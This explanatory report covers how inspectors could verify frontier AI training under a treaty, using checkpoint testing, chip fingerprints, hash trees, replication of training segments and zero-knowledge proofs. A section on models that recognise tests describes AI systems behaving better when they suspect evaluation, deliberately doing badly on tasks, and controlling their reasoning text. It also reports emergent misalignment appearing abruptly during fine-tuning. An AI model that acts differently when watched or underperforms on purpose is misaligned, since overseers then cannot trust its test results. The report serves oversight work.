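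Forecasts can partly make up for what a checkpoint does not show. Developers already use loss to predict how strong a model will be after pre-training. Inspectors could also look at how much a developer's earlier models gained between a given stage of training and release. If the usual gain was 15 to 20 points and an agreement set its limit at 180, a checkpoint that scored 165 should already prompt a closer look. A new post-training method can make such a forecast wrong, as happened with the first reasoning models, so inspectors need to allow a wide margin and also test the finished model.

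The scores also have wide margins of error. METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, but its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not put a firm upper bound on its abilities. Inspectors could not have used this estimate to determine whether the model complied with a 24-hour limit.

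### How often to test

Inspectors cannot examine every checkpoint thoroughly. Under the EU code, most evaluations should get at least 20 business days, longer than a thousand H100s would need to complete the 70-billion-parameter run described earlier. Outside testers have often had much less time. Those testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week, according to Charnock and colleagues, who consider one to three weeks enough to find obvious weaknesses but usually too short to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

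Cheap measurements can fill the gaps. On each saved checkpoint, inspectors could compute the loss and run a few automated tests. The ECI suits this because its method, item response theory, places models and tests on the same scale. In a common form, a model with ability A is expected to score

1 / (1 + exp(−k(A − D)))

on a test with difficulty D, where k describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Each result narrows the range of plausible values for A, so any subset of the tests yields an estimate, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains. Inspectors could then reserve full examinations for moments when much is likely to change, such as the end of pre-training or the start of a new kind of reinforcement learning.

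Reinforcement learning deserves closer attention than its share of the FLOP might suggest. Each update changes the attempts from which the model learns next, so a scoring error can spread through later training. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 software frameworks for this kind of training. Thirteen include a way to check whether abilities have improved, but none includes a way to audit risks, so inspectors would probably have to bring their own auditing tools.

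A model's behaviour can also change abruptly during training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 code examples for about 40 steps, saving a checkpoint roughly every five steps. At each checkpoint, they measured how well the model had learned to write insecure code and had it complete 240 neutral sentences three times each. Another model scored the completions. For comparison, they trained each model separately on secure code.

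Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both repetitions. Three others did so in one repetition. Across these seven cases of misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task at the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven, a developer could have stopped training there and kept at least 90 per cent of the task performance. In one repetition, the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, behaved normally up to step 8 and then deteriorated sharply.

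An inspector who tested that model at step 8 would have cleared it, and its score on the coding task would not have predicted the later change. These fine-tuning runs were very short, so their timing is weak evidence about a run that lasts months. But they show that a model that passes at one checkpoint may fail at the next, and that inspectors should always test the final weights.

More frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If a test wrongly signals danger in 2 per cent of cases, 20 independent tests of harmless checkpoints will produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time. An agency should therefore repeat any test that signals danger, preferably with a different method, before it halts a training run on thousands of chips.

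Tests timed to a model's public release would come too late, because developers can use a model before releasing it. Anthropic was already using its best internal model of November 2026, which scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan proposes waiting some days after training ends before using a new model for AI research, to leave time for tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's who can test unreleased models. A treaty that allowed training could require both measures.

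### Models that recognise tests

Test results mean less if a model can recognise a test and behaves better because of it. Anthropic's system cards, which report on its models' abilities and risks, include recent results from automated tests for misaligned behaviour. Lower scores are better, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. Kaplan takes this as preliminary evidence that larger pre-trained models are easier to align. But Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for evaluation awareness, so some of its good behaviour may depend on recognising the tests.

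Testers can check the reasoning a model writes before answering for signs that it is aware of being tested, but this method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning text when asked. Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of tests as loss falls, and today's methods of auditing alignment to become less effective.

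A model's ability to recognise tests undermines tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. If a model deliberately does badly on a task, fine-tuning on good solutions will often recover the skill. No comparable procedure shows how a model would behave if it believed that nobody was watching. With white-box access, inspectors could look for internal activity that corresponds to recognising a test, suppress it and repeat the scenario. They could also run the same scenario on a series of checkpoints. If bad behaviour disappears around when the model starts to remark that the scenario looks artificial, training may have taught it to recognise tests without much improving its behaviour outside them.

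A rule that pauses a run only after worrying results works badly when models can recognise tests, because the most capable models may produce the fewest worrying results. Good results would no longer be enough to let a run continue, though bad ones would still justify a pause. A stricter rule could require the operator to show that the model behaves equally well when it does not suspect it is being tested. Any remaining doubt would then count against the operator, as it does in MIRI's rules for chips. Since nobody can yet show this reliably for a frontier model, such a rule might stop every advanced run. A more workable version would set a maximum rate of test recognition. Above that rate, good results on behaviour would not count, and inspectors would have to rely on fine-tuning and white-box tests.

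## Saving, sealing and collecting checkpoints

Fine-tuning and white-box tests are only useful if inspectors have the right weights, but an operator could train one model and hand over another. Shavit's 2023 scheme therefore collects evidence from the chips and requires the operator to explain it.

### Fingerprints from the chips

A large model does not fit in the memory of a single chip, so the operator splits the weights into shards and each chip holds one. In Shavit's proposed scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the work at random moments, on average once every ten days. It copies the shard into storage that the operator controls and computes the copy's hash, which serves as a fingerprint. The firmware then saves the fingerprint in a part of the chip's memory that no other program can write to. Alternatively, it signs the fingerprint and sends it to a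 server that the verifier trusts, and the chip resumes work once the server confirms receipt. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before an interruption.

The operator keeps a full training transcript of every run and gives the verifier the transcript's hashes. Small runs are included because the verifier cannot tell from a shard alone how large a run it came from.

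Inspectors then pick chips at random from a register. They either visit the data centre or have the servers brought to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the operator must name the declared run that explains it, and the explanation has to pass two checks:

1. The operator produces the saved shard, and its hash must equal the fingerprint exactly.
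2. Training that restarts from an earlier checkpoint in the declared transcript must lead to the same shard, apart from small rounding differences.

The second check requires some repetition of the training and a facility that both sides trust. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines the same two kinds of check in its design for auditing fine-tuning.

Shavit adds two rules that make false explanations harder. First, every run would have to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short seed, to stop an operator from declaring one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last ended. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so an agreement would have to count it as a continuation of an earlier run or, like MIRI's draft, give it a separate limit. Second, the operator would have to commit to its settings and the order of its data before training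 begins, when it cannot yet know which weights the chips will log. The second rule works for pre-training, but Shavit sees no obvious way to extend it to reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own data during training.

### What the chips would need

The firmware has to find the weights in memory, even though different training programs store them in different places. The chip must accept only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and the manufacturer must sign only versions that log fingerprints. The chip must also block downgrades to older versions that lack logging, and let outsiders verify which version it is running. If a government could pressure the manufacturer into building a secret off switch, its rivals would also want to examine the design of the security components.

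Chips in use in 2026 meet some of these requirements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fused into it at manufacture, starts only with signed firmware and can issue signed reports about its state, but it does not log weights. Ansari classes methods like Shavit's as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Nvidia also designed the H100's protections for cloud customers who share hardware, and they still fall well short of protecting against a state that has the chip in its own laboratory.

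Scher and Thiergart suggest mounting a separate, tamper-resistant processor next to existing chips, where it could save snapshots of their memory. In November 2024, they thought developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it. In April 2026, Ansari still rated this approach as needing research.

Shavit does not expect any chip to withstand an attacker with unlimited time and physical access. But most such attacks damage the chip, and inspectors could find the damage afterwards. Ansari also considers visible traces of tampering a more realistic standard than a tamper-proof chip. Random inspections would therefore be necessary even if every chip reported its fingerprints automatically.

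### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a fraction f of the chips would reveal a violation if someone inspected them. Each random inspection misses with probability 1 − f, so the chance that n inspections find at least one such chip is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a forbidden run takes up 1 per cent of the fleet, 300 inspections have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. If it takes up 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and the verifier needs about 3,000 inspections to get back to 95. A larger fleet requires more inspections only because the same run takes up a smaller share of it.

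Shavit calculates f by multiplying the share of chips that took part in the run by the chance that a participating chip logged a fingerprint. If a chip logs fingerprints at random, r times a day on average, the chance that it logs at least one in T days is 1 − exp(−rT). At an average of one fingerprint every ten days, the chance is 95 per cent after a month.

Fingerprints from before a run crosses the limit are not incriminating, because a permitted run could have produced them too. Shavit therefore calculates the chance of catching a run that reaches twice the limit. For an operator with 100,000 H100s and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the second 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy about 390 chips for 30 days at full speed, which makes f about 0.37 per cent. The verifier would have to inspect roughly 820 chips that month for a 95 per cent chance of finding one of the 390. Spreading the run over fewer chips and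 more months barely helps the operator, because inspectors then have more opportunities to pick each chip.

Larger runs are much easier to catch. Shavit calculates that, for a fleet of 100,000 H100s, a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run within 30 days of its end would require about 24,300 inspections a year for a run the size of GPT-3 and 771 for one of about 10²⁵ FLOP. For a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, detecting a 10²⁵ FLOP run would require about 232,000 inspections a year.

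All these figures assume that inspectors choose chips at random and that the operator cannot predict the choice or swap chips afterwards. They also assume that inspectors recognise every incriminating fingerprint or sign of tampering they find. Most importantly, the register of chips must be complete. If the forbidden run uses chips missing from the register, f is zero and no number of inspections will find it. The same is true of the chips that Shavit would exempt from logging. Several operators could also share a run so that each contributes only a small fraction of its chips. The verifier would then have to treat their chips as a single fleet.

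### How much data a run produces

Until chips can log their own weights, verifiers would have to rely on the checkpoints that the operator saves. According to *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a full checkpoint usually takes 14 bytes per parameter, with 2 for the 16-bit weight used in the calculations and 12 for a 32-bit master copy and the two running averages of the Adam algorithm. For a trillion-parameter model, the 16-bit weights alone take up 2 terabytes (TB) and the full checkpoint 14 TB. A thousand full checkpoints take up 14,000 TB, or 14 petabytes (PB).

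A link of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, if nothing slows it down:

| Data from a trillion-parameter model | Size | Transfer time at 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from one checkpoint | 2 TB | 27 minutes |
| One full checkpoint | 14 TB | 3.1 hours |
| Weights from 1,000 checkpoints | 2 PB | 19 days |
| 1,000 full checkpoints | 14 PB | 130 days |

Real checkpoints are about the same size or somewhat larger. MLCommons, an industry group that runs computing benchmarks, uses 15 TB for a model with a trillion parameters in one of its benchmarks, and slides from OpenSFS (2026) list 18 TB for the same benchmark.

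The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, gives figures for an actual training run. Beam has 501 billion parameters, and a full pre-training checkpoint took up 7.7 TB, or 15.4 bytes per parameter. Only 23.4 billion of the parameters are active for any one token, so pre-training took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the six-operations rule. A checkpoint, however, has to store all the parameters. Reflection saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. According to the report, the first 3,547 steps were 0.75 per cent of the training, which implies about 473,000 steps and 1,900 checkpoints. Together, the checkpoints would fill 14.6 PB, as much as the thousand checkpoints of the larger model above.

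Reflection saved a checkpoint about every 20 minutes during pre-training, which took less than four weeks. A 10 Gbit/s link takes 1.7 hours to transfer one of these checkpoints, so it could have transferred only about one in five during the run. In the main reinforcement-learning run, a full checkpoint was 14.5 TB, and Reflection saved one every two steps.

Developers don't normally keep all this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping the last three checkpoints and deleting older ones automatically. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) saved its 923 GB full checkpoints on the training machine's own drive, where they would be lost if the machine was replaced. It exported the 16-bit weights, about 225 GB, separately. A duty to keep checkpoints would therefore require developers to buy storage they otherwise wouldn't. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examines a 504-chip cluster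 where stored data grew from about 450 TB to 963 TB in 55 days. The cluster's total storage capacity was 2,252 TB, less than a sixth of what 1,000 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would need.

An agreement could set its own checkpoint interval, such as one for every 0.1 per cent of the declared FLOP, which would give a thousand per run whatever the operator's hardware. It should not simply require operators to keep every checkpoint they save, because that number depends mainly on how they deal with hardware failures. MLCommons estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 967 checkpoints a day, or more than 14 PB of data for a trillion-parameter model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that normally saves to permanent storage only every 100 steps, or about every half hour. When a chip fails,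 its group copies the current state from a healthy group.

Moving the files to the verifier takes much longer than saving them on site, especially over a deliberately slow connection like Plan A's. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*, part of the Aurora supercomputer's storage system wrote nearly 1 TB a second, enough to save a model with 405 billion parameters in under ten seconds. At that speed, saving 14 PB would take about four hours.

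### Hash trees

A hash is small enough to send out of a data centre over even a very slow connection. A hash tree combines many hashes into one and lets the operator later reveal a single item, and prove it was included, without revealing the others. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) applied this standard cryptographic tool to training records.

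Suppose a run has 1,024 checkpoints. The operator hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes. After ten rounds of pairing and hashing, one hash remains, called the root. The operator signs the root and gives it to the verifier. A change to any checkpoint would change the root.

To open one checkpoint, the operator hands it over together with ten other hashes, one from each round. The verifier computes the checkpoint's hash a₀ and works its way up:

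a₁ = H(a₀ | b₀), a₂ = H(a₁ | b₁), …, a₁₀ = H(a₉ | b₉)

Here H is the hash function, the vertical bar means that two hashes are joined, and b₀ to b₉ are the hashes the operator supplies. If a₁₀ equals the root, the checkpoint belongs to the record. The ten hashes take up 320 bytes and reveal nothing useful about the other 1,023 checkpoints. Someone could guess a short entry, such as a step size, and test the guess against the hash. The operator can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

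For a thousand checkpoints, a plain list of hashes would work almost as well, since it takes only 32 kilobytes. Trees become more useful when the record also covers individual shards and batches of training data. In a tree with a billion entries, opening one takes 30 hashes. For each checkpoint, Berghoff's tree includes the number of steps so far, the weights and the list of data used before the next checkpoint. A verifier can therefore check a stretch of training without seeing the rest of the data.

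The operator should send an updated root after every checkpoint. If it hands over the root only at the end, it can rewrite the whole record until then.

### Three rules for collecting checkpoints

An agreement could give the verifier only the fingerprints, some checkpoints on demand, or all of them. For a trillion-parameter model with a thousand checkpoints, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Data the verifier receives | Main advantage | Main weakness |
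|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints only | 32 kilobytes | The weights stay with the operator | The verifier cannot test the model or the record |
| Checkpoints on challenge | About 320 TB for 20 stretches of training | The operator does not know in advance which parts it must reveal | Short falsified stretches often escape |
| Every checkpoint | 14 PB, or 2 PB for the weights alone | The verifier can apply new tests to old checkpoints | The verifier holds a complete set of valuable secrets |

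The figure for the second rule assumes that each stretch requires a full checkpoint at its start and only the weights at its end. The transfer would take about three days at 10 Gbit/s.

Fingerprints alone would suit a warning-only agreement like Daley's. If a dispute arose later, the operator could open the relevant part of the record. But the fingerprints are useless once the files are deleted, so this rule must also require the operator to keep the files.

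Challenges give the operator a reason to keep the whole record accurate, though sampling has the same limits here as with chips. In an example from Berghoff, the operator has falsified five of 2,500 stretches between checkpoints, and a verifier who checks 50 has about a 10 per cent chance of detecting the falsification. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the verifier would have to check about 45 per cent of all stretches. Missed falsifications matter because, as Berghoff warns, a falsified stretch may contain many more training steps than the operator declares.

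Collecting every checkpoint removes the risk that the operator loses or deletes a file. It would also let inspectors who discover a new dangerous ability trace when it first appeared. But transferring all the full checkpoints would take longer than many training runs, and a theft from the verifier would expose the model at every stage of its development. Few developers would accept this, and an agency that tests only some of the checkpoints would gain little from holding the rest.

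The best choice is probably to fingerprint every checkpoint, challenge a random sample, and always give the verifier access to the final model. The verifier should draw the sample only after it has received the fingerprints, and should treat a missing checkpoint as a failed check. It could also draw a sample each week and then let the operator delete most of the checkpoints it did not choose. In a three-month run, the operator would need to store only about 1.1 PB of recent checkpoints at a time, plus those it has to keep permanently. However, inspectors who became suspicious later could no longer go back to most of the earlier checkpoints.

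## Checking the training record by repeating parts of it

A verifier that holds the fingerprints of a training record can test the record by repeating some of the training. It picks a segment, the steps between two saved checkpoints. The operator provides both checkpoints, the batches of data and the settings, and the verifier confirms that they match the fingerprints. It then loads the first checkpoint, runs the same steps and compares the result with the second. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to verify practically every property of a run, including the model's architecture, settings and data, because the operator has to supply the entire transcript.

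The check only works one segment at a time. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs that follow the same procedure from different random starting weights end at different, equally valid weights, so there is no single correct result to compare with. But repeating a few steps from a fixed checkpoint, on fixed batches, gives the same result each time, apart from small rounding differences.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced this kind of check to settle disputes over who owns a model. The owner keeps a log of the weights during training, the data points used at each step, signatures of those data points, and the settings. Anyone who claims the model has to produce such a log, and a judge repeats selected training steps from it. The scheme only has to stop a thief who uses less computation than the original training took.

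Making a false record cost at least as much as training is too low a standard for a treaty, since a state hiding a forbidden model might pay more than that. Researchers have also found ways to forge records that pass the checks in early schemes. Later work responded by setting the starting weights and data order in advance and comparing results more finely.

Random sampling works here as it does for chips. Suppose the operator has forged 10 of 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 206, chosen at random. The sample misses any given forged segment with a probability of 0.794, and misses all ten with a probability of about 0.794¹⁰, or 10 per cent. The verifier therefore catches at least one with 90 per cent probability. For the same probability, the verifier would need 23 repetitions if the operator had forged 100 segments, but 900 if the operator had forged only one. Repeating a fifth of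 a large run takes a lot of computation, so less demanding tests that point to suspicious segments are valuable.

### Tests for memorised data and unusual weight changes

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed such tests in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They aim to reject every false record that anyone could feasibly compute, which is a higher standard than proof-of-learning's, but they do not prove that their protocol meets it.

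Like Shavit's scheme, the protocol fixes the starting weights and the order of the data in advance. A single random seed s determines both, and the operator has to compute it from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) | H(d₂) | … | H(dₙ) | r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the data points, H is a hash function and r is a random number that lets the operator run several experiments on the same data. Changing one bit of one data point completely changes the order of the data. An operator that swaps in another dataset afterwards would therefore have to explain checkpoints that reflect the old order.

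The verifier can detect this order because models briefly remember what they have just seen. For a data point d and a checkpoint, Choi and colleagues define

memorisation = average loss on held-out data − loss on d.

This value tends to jump at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on d, and then fade. To test the order, the verifier samples data points from the segment the operator claims and counts how many have a larger jump than the median training point. If the claimed order is false, about half should exceed the median. If 65 out of 100 do, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 0.2 per cent, which supports the operator's claim.

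A similar comparison with held-out data gives an upper estimate of how much of the declared data the operator skipped. The verifier also measures how far the weights moved between each pair of checkpoints and looks for segments that differ from their neighbours. It then repeats the suspicious segments and some chosen at random.

For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined models with up to 1 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of public models with a published data order. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models but weakened near the end of training, when the step size shrinks.

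The tests exposed a record joined from two runs, as well as checkpoints that did not come from training. With a sample of 1 per cent of the data, they also distinguished honest segments from ones where the operator had skipped as little as 5 per cent. Undeclared extra data was harder to find. The memorisation test missed it completely, because a verifier cannot test texts it does not know about. But when the researchers added 5 per cent programming code to one segment, the weights moved unusually far, and repeating the segment confirmed the mismatch.

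For the new tests, the verifier uses about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training run. It computes roughly four losses for each data point in a 1 per cent sample, and each loss takes about a third as much compute as training on that point. Repeating segments of the training run takes additional compute.

Small additions in a few segments can still go undetected. This hardly matters for a limit on total FLOP, because a run far above the limit needs a lot of undeclared training. It matters more for a ban on particular data, since a small collection of texts may be enough to teach a dangerous skill. The verifier also receives the data, code and weights under the protocol. Choi and colleagues suggest addressing this by running the protocol on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, which has its own difficulties.

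### Why honest repetitions differ

Computers store the numbers in a model with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because the format can't represent 257 and rounds it down, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Chips usually add in a more precise format, which makes the errors much smaller, but every training step contains an enormous number of additions.

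A chip divides a long sum among many units that work in parallel, and they may finish in a different order each time. Another type of chip may divide the sum differently. *DASH* (2026) compared ten repetitions of the same backward pass and found that the gradients differed by around 0.0001 with ordinary software but were bit-for-bit identical with deterministic software, which fixes the order of the additions.

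Determinism slows training, mostly in the backward pass of attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. According to *FoldAttention* (2026), the backward pass takes 24 per cent longer in the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3 and 19 per cent longer in that of FlashAttention-4, both widely used programs. FoldAttention's own deterministic method nearly eliminates the slowdown. With it, a complete training step for a 1-billion-parameter model took within 0.5 per cent of the usual time.

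In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, reported measurements on a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, trained on eight H100s. Determinism added 1.6 per cent to the training time with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 per cent with 4,096 and 8.2 per cent with 8,192. But when several chips split the calculations within each layer and had to add up their partial results, the deterministic settings cut the speed of this exchange by 64 to 89 per cent. The researchers expect a purpose-built program to avoid most of the loss, but have not built one.

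Even if training were perfectly deterministic, some honest records would not match, because chips occasionally make errors without reporting them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at about one error in 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, which implies between 100 and 1,000 errors in a run of 10 million chip-hours. If 100 errors were spread at random over 1,000 segments, nearly a tenth of the segments would fail an exact comparison. An agreement that requires identical bits therefore needs a procedure for handling such errors, or inspectors will accuse honest operators.

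### OVIG: tolerating honest differences

OVIG accepts small differences between the original training and the repeat, and tries to measure how large they can be when the work was done honestly. It considers a commercial setting, in which a customer pays a company to fine-tune a model and suspects that the company may skip work or tamper with the result. The company controls its chips, software and data, and knows the rules of the check. After the company has committed to its record, a committee with an honest majority repeats random segments of the training.

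At the end of a segment, the committee computes one gradient from its own weights and another from the company's, using the same batch of data. It compares these gradients instead of the weights because gradients preserve some deviations that the update would shrink in the weights. The committee then ranks the differences between the two gradients by size. At a series of percentiles from the smallest to the largest, the difference must stay below three times the value found in honest repetitions. The comparison covers the whole range because a single average could hide a large change to a few weights.

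The researchers repeated the same training on ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, to find the honest values. They used two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. The largest was Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, though most experiments trained only about 25 million of them. The check wrongly rejected at most 0.43 per cent of honest steps without the threefold margin. When the limits came from a different dataset or setup, it wrongly rejected up to 1.1 per cent, even with the margin.

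The check caught every simulated case in which the company dropped a tenth of a batch, reused an old gradient, calculated with less precision or altered the input. On Qwen3-4B, manipulations designed to change particular answers succeeded in 86 per cent of cases when unrestricted, but never when they had to stay small enough to pass OVIG. The rate was still 86 per cent under a version of the memorisation test from Choi and colleagues. A check modelled on proof-of-learning, which uses the overall distance between weights, blocked every manipulation when segments were one step long but none when they were 2,000 steps long.

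Verification takes far fewer resources when the segments are longer. For a fine-tuning run of a million steps, segments of 2,000 steps reduced the stored records from 90.6 TB to less than 50 GB. If a committee of five checked 5 per cent of the segments, total computation rose by 14.3 per cent, not counting the initial work on different chips.

However, a 5 per cent sample covers only 25 of the 500 segments, so if the company had falsified ten, the committee would miss them all about 60 per cent of the time. OVIG compensates by requiring a deposit that the company loses if it fails a check. In the researchers' example, a deposit of about $493 is enough to make cheating unprofitable. Nobody can set a comparable deposit for a state that wants a decisive military advantage, so a treaty would have to check more segments. Its inspectors would also need new measurements for each large change in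 chips, software or model. OVIG also does not keep the data secret from the committee.

### Training Witnesses: a hash for every step

Training Witnesses proposes making a small record of every training step and repeating a random sample of steps during the run, instead of saving large checkpoints so that someone else can repeat the training later. The verifier then mostly checks hashes and signatures.

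Before and after each training step, the program multiplies the weight tables by fixed matrices that compress them into much smaller tables, then hashes the results. It also hashes the optimizer state and the batch of data. The hash of the weights after one step must match the hash before the next, so nobody can swap the model between steps unnoticed. For about 1 per cent of steps, chosen only after the operator has committed to the result, the program restores the earlier state, repeats the step and compares the two results.

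The compression makes hashing fast enough to do at every step but discards information. The researchers show that a change that doesn't show in the compressed tables must alter many weights, which makes it easier to find when a step is repeated. They also tried to alter a finished model with 100 million parameters while keeping its compressed tables the same. The check detected every altered model they report.

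If an operator falsifies a single step, there is a 99 per cent chance that the program will not repeat it. With 230 falsified steps, the chance that none is repeated falls to about 10 per cent. In the experiments, the method almost always detected added, missing and exchanged data when the amount was large enough to corrupt a model. It did better than the tests of Choi and colleagues, particularly with added data. Verifiers can also ask whether a particular text was part of the training data, without seeing the rest.

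The largest model in the tests had 2.02 billion parameters and trained on two H100s. Training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. That overhead is modest for an academic experiment, but a 1.19-fold slowdown would extend a 90-day training run to 107 days.

The threat model assumes that the operator is malicious and controls the training code, data, memory and storage, but not the small program that signs the record. This program runs on the operator's own machine, and its code is scrambled to make it hard to understand or change. The practical version is secure only if the operator cannot forge the program's behaviour. A company that submits results to a public ranking may find forgery too much trouble, but a state with months of access and a strong motive might not. For a treaty, the signing program would have to run on separate hardware that inspectors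 could trust, or the operator would have to prove cryptographically that the program ran correctly.

### Proving a step without showing it

Zero-knowledge proofs let an operator prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. For training, the operator would commit to its weights and data, carry out a step and produce a proof that the new weights follow from the old ones. The verifier could then check the step without seeing the weights or data.

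To create a proof, a program rewrites the calculation as a long list of equations. The operator commits to every intermediate value, and random questions then test whether the values satisfy the equations. A false value will fail with overwhelming probability. The verifier needs only milliseconds to seconds to check the proof, but the operator needs far longer to make it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* collects recent figures, which come from different hardware and are not directly comparable:

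| What the proof covers | System | Largest model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass over 2,048 tokens | zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 13 minutes |
| Generating text | Attestable | 31 billion | 0.02 seconds per token |
| One step of fine-tuning | VeriLoRA | 13 billion | about 4 minutes |

The fine-tuning proof takes about a thousand times as long as the training step itself. It covers LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the proof for one step uses about 2.9 TB of memory in total, and fits on one chip only because the program handles one layer at a time. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody had yet proved a full training step of a large language model in the number formats that chips use.

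*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of this work by proving less. The auditor chooses some texts, and the operator proves that a committed checkpoint achieves a claimed value on them, such as a certain loss. The proof hides the weights but reveals the architecture. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens of text, it takes about 131 seconds, regardless of how long the model was trained. Inspectors could use such proofs to follow a model's loss without receiving checkpoints, but they would not learn how much computation was used to reach that loss.

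Random challenges can make proofs practical even when each proof takes a lot of compute. At a thousandfold overhead, proving every step would take as much compute as a thousand training runs. But if 1 per cent of the steps are false, the verifier needs proofs for only about 230 random steps to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a false one, however long the run is. Those proofs would take as much compute as 230,000 ordinary steps, which is 23 per cent of the compute for a million-step run but more than twice the compute for a 100,000-step run. Large models would therefore need either a much lower overhead or smaller challenges.

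Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose having the operator repeat smaller parts of the training. During training, the operator commits to six tables of intermediate results for each layer. Devices on the network separately hash the data that passes between servers, which makes it harder to fabricate a consistent record of training that never happened. The verifier then picks a step and part of its calculation. The operator repeats that part on its own chips and proves that randomly chosen entries agree with the commitments. If 1 per cent of a table's entries are wrong, a check of 4,605 entries has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing them all. The proof follows the chips' rounding rules and keeps the architecture secret.

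For Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, they estimate that proving one matrix multiplication would take 20 seconds on 1,024 chips and cost about $12. Proving a complete step would take seven hours and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run would cost $1.4 billion, against a training budget of $100 million. They propose a mix of 10,000 small challenges, 600 medium ones and ten complete steps, which would cost about $326,000. Determinism and hashing would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training.

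Checking only the amount of training could take even less computation. If an operator secretly trained on twice the declared amount of data, about half of its steps would contain batches missing from the commitment. Seven random checks would detect the extra training with 99 per cent probability.

These figures are estimates for a system that does not exist yet. The researchers think a usable prototype would take about 36 months and that proving the backward pass is the riskiest part. The design also does not cover models that activate only some of their weights for each token. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore keeps repetition in an isolated facility as its main plan and treats proofs as an alternative in case they mature. That order seems right for a treaty in the next few years. Proofs would become more attractive if operators refused to let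 anyone else handle their weights.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Choi and colleagues' protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the operator cannot compute the seed from data that the model has not yet generated. To check a reinforcement learning run, a verifier would have to check the updates to the weights, how the model produced its attempts, and how the operator scored them.

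For every attempt, the record needs to include the task, the version of the weights that generated the answer, the random seed, the sampling settings and the text. It should also include attempts that the operator discarded, since otherwise the verifier cannot tell whether the selection followed the declared rule. Storing all this takes fairly little space. At 4 bytes per token, a trillion tokens take up 4 TB, less than a third of the size of one full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model.

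Repeating the attempts exactly is harder. A tiny rounding difference can make the model choose a different word, which may change everything after it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that produced identical answers in 1,000 repetitions with an 8-billion-parameter model but reduced throughput by about 61.5 per cent. A later version cut the loss to about 34 per cent, and its developers extended the approach to make reinforcement learning fully reproducible.

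*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a method that avoids that slowdown. The method records details such as the type of chip, the exact weights and how the chips divided the work, so that a verifier can reproduce the original rounding. It works on Nvidia hardware if the software avoids certain operations whose order can vary. It could also be used to check recorded traffic from an ordinary chatbot service.

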